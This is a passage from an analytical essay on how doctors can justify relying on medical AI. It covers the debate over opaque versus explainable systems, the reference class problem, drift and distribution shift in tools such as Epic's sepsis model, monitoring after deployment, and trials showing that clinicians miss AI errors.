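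In one of their examples, which is awkward for Funer, a nurse has a gut feeling that a patient with breathing trouble is going into cardiac arrest but can't say why, and a model identifies the breathing pattern that supports her judgement. Experienced clinicians often work like this, and the reasons they give when asked may be rationalisations. Funer would presumably reply that a patient can at least question a doctor and check whether her answers are consistent. That is a real advantage, but it would be greater if doctors could always report what led them to a decision.

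### What a patient needs to hear

Arguments against opaque AI systems often concern the patient rather than the doctor. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm 2023) distinguishes two positions. The Validation View is that a doctor may use an opaque system's output if the system has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and medical devices. The Explanation View is that she may use the output only if she gets an explanation that lets her understand why the system produced it.

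Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that doctor and patient make together. He borrows an example from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer, lists their expected side effects, and puts the removal of both breasts first. The woman will surely want to know why this is better than less drastic surgery, and a doctor who can only answer that the system is very accurate has not helped her make an informed choice. For decisions that doctor and patient don't make together, Holm leaves open that validation may sometimes be enough.

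Holm also takes seriously the objection that explanations can mislead. A heat map of a lung scan shows which area influenced the program's result but not what in that area influenced it, so the doctor may assume it was whatever she would have looked for herself. Explanations that a program produces afterwards may not match the actual computation at all. Holm answers that scientific models also simplify, and that the ideal gas law explains the behaviour of gases although no real gas obeys it exactly. The comparison helps only if somebody has tested the explanations as thoroughly as physicists have tested the gas law, and he concedes that much of this work remains to be done.

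He seems right about what the woman needs, but the software may not have to supply it. If trials have compared the two operations, the doctor could answer her question better with their survival and recurrence figures than with an account of how the network weighted its inputs. Durán and Jongsma similarly argue that doctors should be able to explain what the recommended treatments would mean for the patient, but need not be able to explain the algorithm. The problem is harder if the software, because of some pattern in its data, recommends a treatment that nobody has tested for her condition. The doctor then has no independent evidence to offer, and the patient has to accept or reject the recommendation with little basis for judging it.

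The pressure to accept a system's output may be strongest in places like intensive care. In *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025) argue that dependence on a system used in life-critical care becomes harmful when a doctor's inability to assess an output on the spot morally obliges her to follow it. If an alarm signals that she should act and she can't show at the time that it is mistaken, she can't justify the risk of ignoring it. She still formally makes the decision, but she has only one defensible choice. Pozzi and colleagues look for the remedy in the design of her digital work environment, rather than simply leaving it to her to be more critical.

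### Lithium

Alex John London thinks that people who demand explanations from AI systems misunderstand how medicine works. As Funer summarises his 2019 argument, doctors used aspirin for a long time without knowing much about how it worked, and they still cannot explain how lithium works. Some treatments backed by persuasive theories, on the other hand, turned out to be wrong. London adds that a clinician's own judgement is often opaque to everyone else. He concludes that people should worry less about explaining AI systems and more about measuring their accuracy.

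Evidence-based medicine partly supports him. According to *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, it ranks randomised trials and meta-analyses highest as evidence, and intuition and reasoning from mechanisms lowest. A doctor who rejected lithium because nobody can explain how it works would be ignoring better evidence in favour of worse.

But a psychiatrist can look up who took part in the lithium trials, including their ages and diagnoses, and how many of them improved. She can therefore explain why she is prescribing lithium to a particular patient, even though she can't explain how it works. Makers of opaque software could publish the same facts about their tests, so London's comparison can be used to argue for much better test reports.

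Even with better reports, a neural network would still differ from a drug such as lithium, which is the same substance for every patient. The network may rely on different features in different patients, and may get one group right for reasons that don't apply to another. Good results in one group are therefore probably weaker evidence about the next group than they would be for a drug, although drugs can also have unexpected effects in patients whom the trials left out.

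### One patient, several success rates

In a hypothetical case, a company makes software that forecasts whether breast cancer will return within five years of surgery. It tests the software on old records from 2,000 patients, and 1,900 of the forecasts (95%) are right. Only 20 of the patients (1%) are men, which is roughly their share of breast cancer cases.

A hospital then uses the software for a 74-year-old man who carries a harmful variant of BRCA2, a gene linked to breast cancer. The software predicts that his cancer won't return. He repairs watches and would like to avoid chemotherapy because some of the drugs can numb the fingers. His doctor wants to know how often the software is right for patients like him.

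| Group he belongs to | Patients in the test | Forecasts that were right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95% |
| Patients over 70 | 400 | 388 | 97% |
| BRCA2 carriers | 50 | 44 | 88% |
| Men | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| Male BRCA2 carriers over 70 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Each of these groups is a reference class, a set of cases over which someone counts successes. All five rates are correct and all five groups include him, so the software has no single reliability for this man until someone chooses a class. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Beyond Automation* describes the clinical version as the question of whether a probability can reasonably count as knowledge "for this decision, in this patient, under these conditions".

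The large groups provide plenty of data, but mostly about people who differ from him, and the smallest group, which resembles him closely, consists of one person. Even the 85% figure for men comes from only 20 patients, so by the usual statistical standard the true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The software may work as well for men as for women, or far worse.

The software's overall accuracy would hardly show the difference, since it would still have been 94% if the software had been wrong about all 20 men.

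It is sensible to use the narrowest group that has enough patients in it and ignore differences that don't affect the forecast. Deciding which differences matter takes medical knowledge. Whether the man is left-handed is almost certainly irrelevant, but his sex may well matter, since his hormones differ from those of most patients in the test and menopause, which affects treatment in women, doesn't apply to him. Without the experts whom Buhr and colleagues leave out of their tests, a doctor can have all the results and still not know which one to use.

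On a careful reading of computational reliabilism, the doctor has good grounds to believe the forecast for a woman who resembles most of those in the test, but much weaker grounds to believe the forecast for the man, because the validation included too few men. Supporters of the Validation View should agree, since the passage Holm quotes to represent them, by Ghassemi and colleagues, calls for validation across "as many diverse and distinct populations as possible". A psychiatrist who followed London's advice would also ask whether the lithium trials had included people like her patient.

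Schmidt and colleagues' argument seems to apply to both patients. The doctor cannot check either forecast, so she knows neither to be true. That may be correct, but it is not much help in the clinic, where she ought to give the woman's forecast more weight because she has far better evidence about her. A success rate with a margin of error can express this difference, which is lost if forecasts are only sorted into known and not known.

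Critical engagement could help a patient like the man. If the software is transparent, the doctor may see that it classed him as premenopausal because somebody left that field blank. She can then discard the forecast without any statistics about men. If the software is opaque, she faces a milder form of the dilemma that Lim and colleagues describe. It is milder because overruling the software is irresponsible only if it is likely to be more accurate than she is for this patient, and nobody has shown that it is.

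She may not realise this, however. If her screen shows only "95% accurate", she will find it hard to justify departing from the forecast, and the obligation that worries Pozzi and colleagues begins. A line stating that the test included only 20 men would give her a reason to hesitate, and she would no longer have to follow the forecast, even though the software would be just as opaque.

On Funer's view, the decision about chemotherapy is serious enough to require insight into how the software reached its forecast. Even with a perfect forecast, the doctor and the watch repairer would still need to discuss how much a lower risk of recurrence is worth to him compared with the feeling in his fingertips. The doctor can tell him that the software has hardly been tried on men, give its forecast little weight, and base her advice on the tumour and on what studies of male patients have found. None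 of the writers would object to that, though they would disagree about how much more she could rely on the forecast if the test had included 2,000 men.

### Who has to hold the evidence

If a good record is enough, the system's maker or a hospital's testing team can keep it for the doctor, as long as they break the results down by type of patient and she can find the relevant ones. An expert, such as the doctor or a colleague who knows the disease better, also has to help choose the patient group.

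Schmidt and colleagues worry about malfunctions, and a study done before the purchase cannot show that the software still works. Somebody has to keep checking, and the doctor has to know that they are doing so. Pozzi and colleagues' argument is about timing. A test report in the hospital's files will not help a doctor who has to act on an output in the next five minutes, so she has to see the important limits when she decides.

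On Funer's view, and on Holm's where patients share in the decision, an outside team can certify a system's accuracy but cannot reason with the patient on the doctor's behalf, so the doctor needs something she can understand and discuss. Lim and colleagues therefore want explanations in plain language and basic AI training for doctors, though they don't make either a condition of using a system.

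Clinicians differ in how much they want to know about a system. In the interview study *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, some said they lacked useful information about how a model worked or how its developers had validated it, while others found the information they received too technical. One clinician expected doctors to rely on AI specialists and didn't think doctors needed to understand everything. An AI expert wanted clinicians to know a system's shortcomings but was wary of overwhelming them with information they couldn't use. A doctor can understand a shortcoming such as the number of men in a test within seconds, without knowing anything about neural networks. But she can't work it out from the forecast on her screen, so whoever ran the test has to tell her.

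## How performance changes in use, and why the doctor cannot see it

A test report describes how a system performed on certain patients, with certain machines and a certain version of the software. Hospitals then use the system on other patients, often for years, while scanners, staff habits and software change. So a doctor who has read the report may be relying on an outdated performance figure, and her own cases will usually give her very little evidence of the change.

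### Other hospitals, other machines

Distribution shift, the mismatch between test data and real use, can come from equipment settings. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* examined the technical data stored with images from 498 breast X-ray systems, most of those in the UK screening programme. Image-processing versions, processing settings and radiation doses differed between systems, and software versions also changed over time. Many of these differences affect how an image looks. The audit did not run any AI on the images, so it did not measure the effect on accuracy. According to the audit, though, the images a product was trained on are likely to be older than the ones it will read.

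One study in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) suggests that such shifts matter. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 stored mammograms from five NHS screening services, where it caught more cancers than the first human reader. The software then ran at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without influencing anyone's care. The live data had shifted enough that the software needed a new threshold for flagging a mammogram. A hospital using the old threshold would have got a different balance of misses and false alarms from the one in the test.

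Shifts can do more damage when a system has learned to rely on features that have nothing to do with disease. Training rewards a program for fitting its examples, so it will use any feature that helps. For example, a hospital might take chest X-rays of its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that prints a label on each image. A program can identify many pneumonia cases there by finding the label. It will also do well in a test on other images from the same hospital, since the label appears in those too. At a hospital whose portable machine prints no label, the program immediately loses that clue.

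Kopanitsa (2026) describes a real case of this in *Validation is not enough*. Zech and colleagues found that a pneumonia detector had learned features specific to particular sites and unrelated to illness. It passed its internal tests easily, but its performance varied a lot between hospitals. A doctor who reads "pneumonia, 87%" on her screen can't tell whether the program detected a shadow on the lung or a label in the corner of the image.

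### The same software with a rarer disease

Hospitals also differ in how common a disease is among their patients, and the positive predictive value rises or falls with it. If a system with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity were used on 10,000 patients in a specialist clinic and 10,000 people who come for screening, a larger share of its positive results would be correct in the clinic, where the disease is more common.

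| | Clinic, 10% have the disease | Screening, 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Healthy people flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 15% |

Two out of three flags are right in the clinic, but fewer than one in six are right at screening. A doctor who learned in the clinic to take every flag seriously would frighten many healthy people if she did the same at screening. The share of correct flags can also fall within a single clinic, for example when it starts to accept patients with vaguer symptoms.

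Real screening can be much further along this scale. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, AI software working alone had a sensitivity of 67.1% and a specificity of 93.0%, but only 1.5% of the women it flagged had cancer. By the study's figures, fewer than 2 in 1,000 of the women screened had the disease. Among the women radiologists flagged, the share with cancer was even lower, at 0.5%, so the software's low figure comes mostly from the rarity of the disease rather than from a fault in the software.

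The table also holds sensitivity and specificity constant, but they often change when the patients change. The best-known example is a sepsis model used across the United States.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the electronic records software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that calculates a sepsis score from the patient's record every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Few people outside the company had checked how well it worked.

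*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's model with which patients developed sepsis. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63.

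With a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), so 843 alerts, about 12%, were for patients who had sepsis. Only 183 of these patients had not received timely antibiotics, and they are the ones an alert helps most.

Some of the difference between 0.63 and Epic's own figures arose because the two analyses defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had used cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Its model was therefore built to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's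 and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. That seems the fairer test, because a doctor gains little from an alert about a condition she is already treating. But a hospital that saw only "0.76 to 0.83" on an information sheet could not tell which test had produced those figures.

Results at other hospitals were mostly poor and varied widely. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the Epic model in two county emergency departments and, like other evaluations, found it poor at ranking patients and at estimating their risk. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC across such studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*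 describes a comparison of nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 patient encounters, in which performance also depended on the hospital. A result from one hospital is therefore not a reliable guide to how the model will perform at another.

Epic then rebuilt the model. It told Becker's Hospital Review that the current international definition of sepsis hadn't existed when the company developed the first version (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Version 2 came out in November 2022. It uses that definition and trains on local data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

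Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured version 2 in use. They followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, starting when each system switched to it, and kept the old model running silently for comparison. At each site they chose the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
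|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC of version 2 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site (the old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84). But its performance still varied a lot between sites, even though all four had tuned the model on their own patients. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and perhaps far fewer. The model ranked patients best where sepsis was rarest. Wong and colleagues think this is because more patients at those sites arrive with sepsis already developing, which is easier to predict than sepsis that starts partway through a complicated hospital stay.

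Even the 60% is a little high. Version 2 cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour before a count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as cases the model didn't catch in time, the share it caught there drops to about 42%.

In August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. A doctor who sees a sepsis score at any of these places needs to know which version produced it before she can use either study.

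### The same hospital, two years later

Drift is distribution shift that builds up over time in one place. Kopanitsa followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered the models, their inputs or their thresholds. One system, which predicted sepsis, had an AUC of 0.80 in the original validation, 0.79 in the first six months of use, and 0.75 after that.

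The model's risk percentages became inaccurate sooner. Kopanitsa measured them with the calibration slope, which is 1 when the forecasts are spread out correctly and falls below 1 when they are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The slope fell from 0.99 to 0.86 in the first six months and then to 0.69. Someone who monitored only the AUC would have seen almost no change in those six months, but any ward that acted at a fixed risk threshold was already relying on wrong percentages.

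Kopanitsa found that the loss of calibration was associated much more closely with missing and late data than with the mix of patients, which seemed to have little effect. The missing or late data included recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and forms that staff hadn't completed when the system ran. This is only an association, reported by one author for four anonymous systems, so the size of the decline may differ at other hospitals. But it suggests that a new documentation routine can degrade a model without anyone in the IT department or on the ward thinking of it as a change to the AI.

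Performance sometimes changes suddenly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts three to four weeks after its first Covid patient because nurses said there were too many. The model may have been raising false alarms because it had not been trained on Covid patients. But more than a quarter of the patients hospitalised in the first wave died or needed intensive care, so many of the alerts may have been accurate but too numerous for the staff to handle.

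It is hard to say how common drift is. Vela and colleagues found that performance got worse over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. *High Time for Pathology AI*, which cites the figure, points out that the combinations came from several fields and that the 91% is not an estimate of how many medical tools will degrade. It treats decline as a risk to watch for rather than a certainty.

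A maker can counter drift by updating its software, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that commercial mammography products get regular updates. An update can improve a system a lot, as Epic's did, but the evidence about the old version no longer describes the one the hospital is running. Buhr and colleagues count a system's history of reliable use as a reason to rely on it, and a substantial update more or less restarts that history.

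### What one doctor could notice

Even an experienced user may not notice a decline. For example, a doctor might read 2,000 cases a year with an image reader. The disease affects 1% of her patients, so she sees 20 true cases. At 90% sensitivity, the software misses an average of 2 of them a year. The hospital then installs a new scanner, sensitivity drops to 80%, and the average rises to 4. This example assumes for now that she eventually learns of every miss.

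The number of misses varies from year to year by chance, so she needs a rule for when to raise the alarm. If she raises it at 5 or more misses, she will raise a false alarm in about 4% of years when the software is working as it should. After the fall in sensitivity, she will raise the alarm in only about 37% of years. Lowering the limit to 4 misses would catch the fall in 59% of years, but would raise the false alarm rate to 13%.

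The usual standard is to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and ask for an 80% chance of catching a real change. With the normal approximation, the number of true cases this takes is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.842 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) / (0.2 − 0.1)]² ≈ 69

where 0.1 and 0.2 are the miss rates before and after the fall, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the values that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. (An exact calculation asks for somewhat more.) At 20 true cases a year, she needs about three and a half years. By then the software has probably changed again, and about seven more of her patients have gone undiagnosed than would have at the old sensitivity.

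Fifty such doctors see 1,000 true cases a year. If they pool their results, they reach 69 true cases in under four weeks. If they each keep their own count with the limit at 5, about 18 or 19 of them will raise the alarm in the first year after the fall, and the other 31 or so will notice nothing unusual. Even in a year when nothing is wrong, about two of the fifty will raise the alarm by chance. So neither the doctor nor the hospital can infer much from a single doctor's alarm.

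A rise in false alarms is easier to notice than a loss of sensitivity. If specificity dropped from 95% to 90%, the same doctor would go from 99 false alarms a year to 198, and she would probably realise within a month or two. The Michigan nurses noticed this kind of change. When sensitivity drops, the system flags slightly fewer patients, and it might even seem to have improved because it interrupts people less.

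### Misses that nobody reports

The doctor in this example found out about every miss, but in most clinics only flagged patients get the test that would confirm or rule out the disease. Before the fall in sensitivity, the software flags 18 of her sick patients and 99 healthy ones, and these 117 people get a biopsy or a second scan. The other 1,883 go home, including the 2 sick patients it missed. After the fall, it flags 16 sick patients and the same 99 healthy ones. The share of flags that are correct drops from 15.4% to 13.9%, a difference much too small to notice in a year. If the doctor calculated sensitivity from confirmed cases alone, and found no missed cases herself, she would get 100% both before and after the fall.

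Some missed patients do come back, but it takes time. Outcomes for Kopanitsa's sepsis system were known within 3 to 14 days, while confirmed diagnoses for a system in outpatient clinics took 2 to 8 weeks. Cancer takes far longer. The NHS study followed women for 39 months after their mammograms, so cancers that were not found at screening had time to appear. With those cancers included, the first human reader's sensitivity was 44% and the software's was 54%. Some of those cancers may have been impossible to see on the original image. Still, a radiologist who counted only the cancers found at screening would have had no reason to suspect that sensitivity was as low as 44%.

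The doctor never hears about other misses, because the patient moves away, goes to another hospital or dies of something else. If our doctor hears about a roughly random half of the misses, the average number she knows about rises from 1 to 2 a year when sensitivity falls. Her alarm at 5 misses then sounds in about 4% of the bad years, so it is nearly useless. Even with the best limit, she would need about 150 true cases, or seven and a half years of work, to meet the usual standard.

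Removing the doctor makes this worse. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers software that reports normal images without a radiologist seeing them. Hospitals normally check quality by auditing discrepancies in radiologists' reports, and they lose that check if no radiologist has reported the image. Incident reports won't replace it, since people rarely file them for medical devices. The article suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample of the images the software reported as normal.

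This is a good idea, but it also needs a large number of cases. If our doctor re-read 200 of her 1,883 unflagged cases, she could expect to find about 0.2 missed patients, or 0.4 after the fall in sensitivity. In most years she'd find none, whether or not sensitivity had fallen. Fifty doctors each doing this would re-read 10,000 images and could expect to find about 11 missed patients before the fall and 21 after it, if they recognised the disease on the second reading.

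Even very large studies can leave out patients whose illness clinicians missed. In their 2026 study of the sepsis model, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if someone had taken a culture and given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated therefore doesn't appear as a case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that every automated way of labelling sepsis depends on what clinicians did.

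### When the prediction changes the outcome

When hospital staff act on a risk prediction, they can prevent the predicted event and so erase the evidence that the prediction was right. Suppose 40 of 1,000 ward patients will go into septic shock if nobody intervenes, and the system flags 100 patients, including 30 of those 40. If staff ignored the flags, the records would show a sensitivity of 75% and a positive predictive value of 30%. If they instead treat every flagged patient and prevent 20 cases of shock, the records will contain only 20 cases, 10 of them flagged. Sensitivity will then appear to be 50% and positive predictive value 10%, even though the system is no less accurate.

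Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, ran simulations on a published hospital model. The model's measured performance fell further when clinicians acted on its alerts more often and when the treatment worked better, even though its real ability stayed the same. The researchers worry that a hospital might therefore retrain or abandon an effective system.

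Part of the drift Kopanitsa measured could be an artefact of this kind. One of the four systems predicted transfers to intensive care and gave the ward team a list of patients at risk. If the team prevented some transfers, the forecasts would look too high. But the overall transfer rate stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, so this probably doesn't explain most of the decline.

An alert can also prompt care that makes it look correct. Suppose the sepsis model flags a patient who has failing kidneys but no infection, and the doctor takes a culture and starts antibiotics to be safe. The patient may then meet the study's definition of sepsis, so the false alarm would count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues say that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They also found no noticeable change in sepsis rates after the switch, though they note that the hospitals already had alerts from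 version 1. The finding is therefore reassuring about the switch itself, but less so about errors that alerts from both versions would cause.

A forecast may even harm patients and look more accurate as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that offers radiotherapy to people in the last stage of cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital reserves it for the patients most likely to survive another six months. Its researchers build a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse outlook, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though theirs are the tumours that respond to it. Without the treatment they die sooner, which makes the model's forecast look accurate.

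In an invented example, 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months, with or without treatment. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 50 survive six months with treatment and 30 without it.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
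| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more people die within six months, but the model's AUC rises because the patients it predicted would do badly now do even worse. The doctors would see most of their patients with fast-growing tumours die, as the model had predicted.

A calibration check would show a discrepancy here, since the model forecast 50% survival for the second group and only 30% survived. But the hospital could easily draw the wrong conclusion and retrain the model on the new records. The forecast for fast-growing tumours would then become 30%, which is accurate for patients who don't get radiotherapy, and the harmful policy would continue with a more accurate forecast to support it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it can't have changed anyone's outcome, so perfectly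 stable calibration is a sign that the model isn't helping with the decision.

Their proofs cover a very simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that used to treat either everybody or nobody. The proofs show that this can happen, and simulations show that it can happen with ordinary-sized treatment effects, but neither shows how often it does. Even in this setting, a higher AUC after deployment can be good or bad news. Telling which requires knowing whom the hospital treated before, whom it treats now, and whether patients want the predicted event or want to avoid it.

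Each way around the problem has a drawback. Ansari and colleagues mention withholding the system's output for randomly chosen patients, which gives a clean measurement but becomes hard to defend once staff depend on the system. A hospital can track whether its patients do better overall, but a good model may make no difference if doctors ignore it, and outcomes can improve for unrelated reasons. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating statistically what would have happened without the extra treatment. This worked in their simulations, but it assumes that the analysts have accounted for everything that influenced both who got treated and how the patients did, and nobody can test that assumption from the data.

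This is well beyond what a doctor can do between appointments. System-level testing needs cases from many doctors and outcomes for at least a random sample of the patients the system didn't flag. Testing risk predictors also requires a record of which treatment each patient received. A doctor can contribute her cases and report the misses she hears about, but somebody else has to collect and analyse them. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitoring often consists of informal feedback from users, occasional audits and incident reports. Few makers seem to have planned for more. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

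## What happens when doctors check AI outputs one by one

A doctor who sees too few cases to measure how often an AI system is right can still check its outputs one at a time. Hospitals often treat this as the last safeguard before an AI error reaches a patient. Researchers have tested it by giving doctors outputs with known errors and counting how many errors they miss.

### Wrong advice to trained doctors

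In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. For each case, they could consult a suggestion from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference works. Half of the doctors received unaltered suggestions, while the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions given to the other half.

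Three doctors scored the reasoning in each answer without knowing which group it came from. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group with unaltered suggestions and 73.3% in the group with planted errors. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because half of the suggestions in the second group were unaltered. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the 14.4-point difference comes entirely from the three altered ones, where the share of correct diagnoses would have dropped by about 29 points, to roughly 62%. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest never saw the planted errors, the doctors who did see them got only about half of those diagnoses right. These are rough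 estimates from a small trial, but they are closer to what a hospital needs to know than the averages are.

The trial shows that 20 hours of AI training isn't enough to prevent automation bias. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, the emergency physician Ashoo (2026) concludes from the trial that training made no difference to the bias, but the trial can't show that because every participant had the training.

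Checking could be better or worse in real practice than in this test. A doctor at the bedside can examine the patient and ask another question. But she will usually see errors in far fewer than three of six cases, and AHRQ warns that people monitor highly reliable machines less carefully. Their attention may then fade further over time, which psychologists call a vigilance decrement. A doctor who has just read 200 correct drafts will probably check the next one less well than a volunteer who knows that researchers are watching.

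### Which errors get through

Ashoo also describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. In simulated encounters, junior clinicians checked medical information from GPT-4o for hallucinations, which are statements a model has made up. By Ashoo's account, they detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. The clinicians did no better when a mistake would have been more dangerous.

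Another trial suggests that doctors catch some kinds of AI error much more often than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to have discharge documents based on either the usual template or a draft by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. Of the 117 children analysed, 58 had AI drafts, and doctors edited 48 of these drafts before signing. They removed 18 of 22 statements that the record didn't support (82%), but caught only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27%).

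The difference makes sense, because a doctor who has just seen the child will probably be surprised to read about an allergy that nobody mentioned. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is much easier to miss. For instance, "NAD" can stand for "no abnormality detected" or "no acute distress". If the doctor meant that the examination was normal and the draft says that the child was in no acute distress, the sentence is plausible and probably true, but it leaves out the examination finding.

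Reviewers judged none of the discrepancies in the doctors' final records to be serious. But with only 58 AI drafts, a true rate of serious errors as high as about 5% could still have produced none.

Doctors can find many errors when they know the patient and someone asks them to look. In a ten-week pilot at Stanford, 11 hospital doctors received a draft summary of each patient's stay every night. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that, in the 100 drafts they gave feedback on, the doctors flagged omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They saw no potential for harm in 88%. These figures come from the doctors' own feedback, so they don't show what share of the errors the doctors found. Doctors can also raise false alarms. They rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators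 decided it posed no risk.

Doctors' edits can also make an AI draft less complete. JUCM, a journal for urgent-care clinicians, summarises a South Korean study in which six emergency doctors wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, with and without AI drafts. On a five-point scale for completeness, notes written without AI scored 4.03, AI drafts edited by doctors scored 4.23, and unedited AI drafts scored 4.34. The doctors may have had good reasons for some of their cuts.

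### Experience and explanations

An earlier image-reading experiment suggests that experience only partly protects doctors from wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When that rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and the most experienced 45%.

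Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of these images correctly. The experiment was small, and a wrong rating doesn't always mean wrong care, since neighbouring points on the scale can lead to the same decision.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations of an AI's output would help. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it came with a heat map as an explanation.

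The researchers also built deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. With a heat map, the drop was still 9.1 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Clinicians could have used the heat map to see that irrelevant parts of the X-ray had influenced the result, but few seem to have done so.

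Later experiments give little reason to think that verbal explanations do better. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 medical students and found that misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Novices are probably the easiest to mislead, but the result is still a problem for anyone who hopes explanations will help doctors separate good outputs from bad ones. Explanations can only do this if they look worse when the answer is wrong, and a fluent model can justify a wrong answer about as smoothly as a right one.

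This doesn't refute Lim and colleagues, because the doctor in their example could look up whether the patient's ethnicity was medically relevant. A heat map doesn't give a doctor anything that specific to investigate.

### Checking the sources

When a doctor asks a language model about a treatment, she can check the answer against its references. Ashoo divides this check into three steps. First, the doctor confirms that the sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them. She then checks whether the model has interpreted them correctly, including their limitations and which patients they excluded. Finally, she decides whether the conclusion follows from all of the evidence and suits her patient. She can complete the first step by opening a few links, but the last takes much of the knowledge she would need to answer the question herself.

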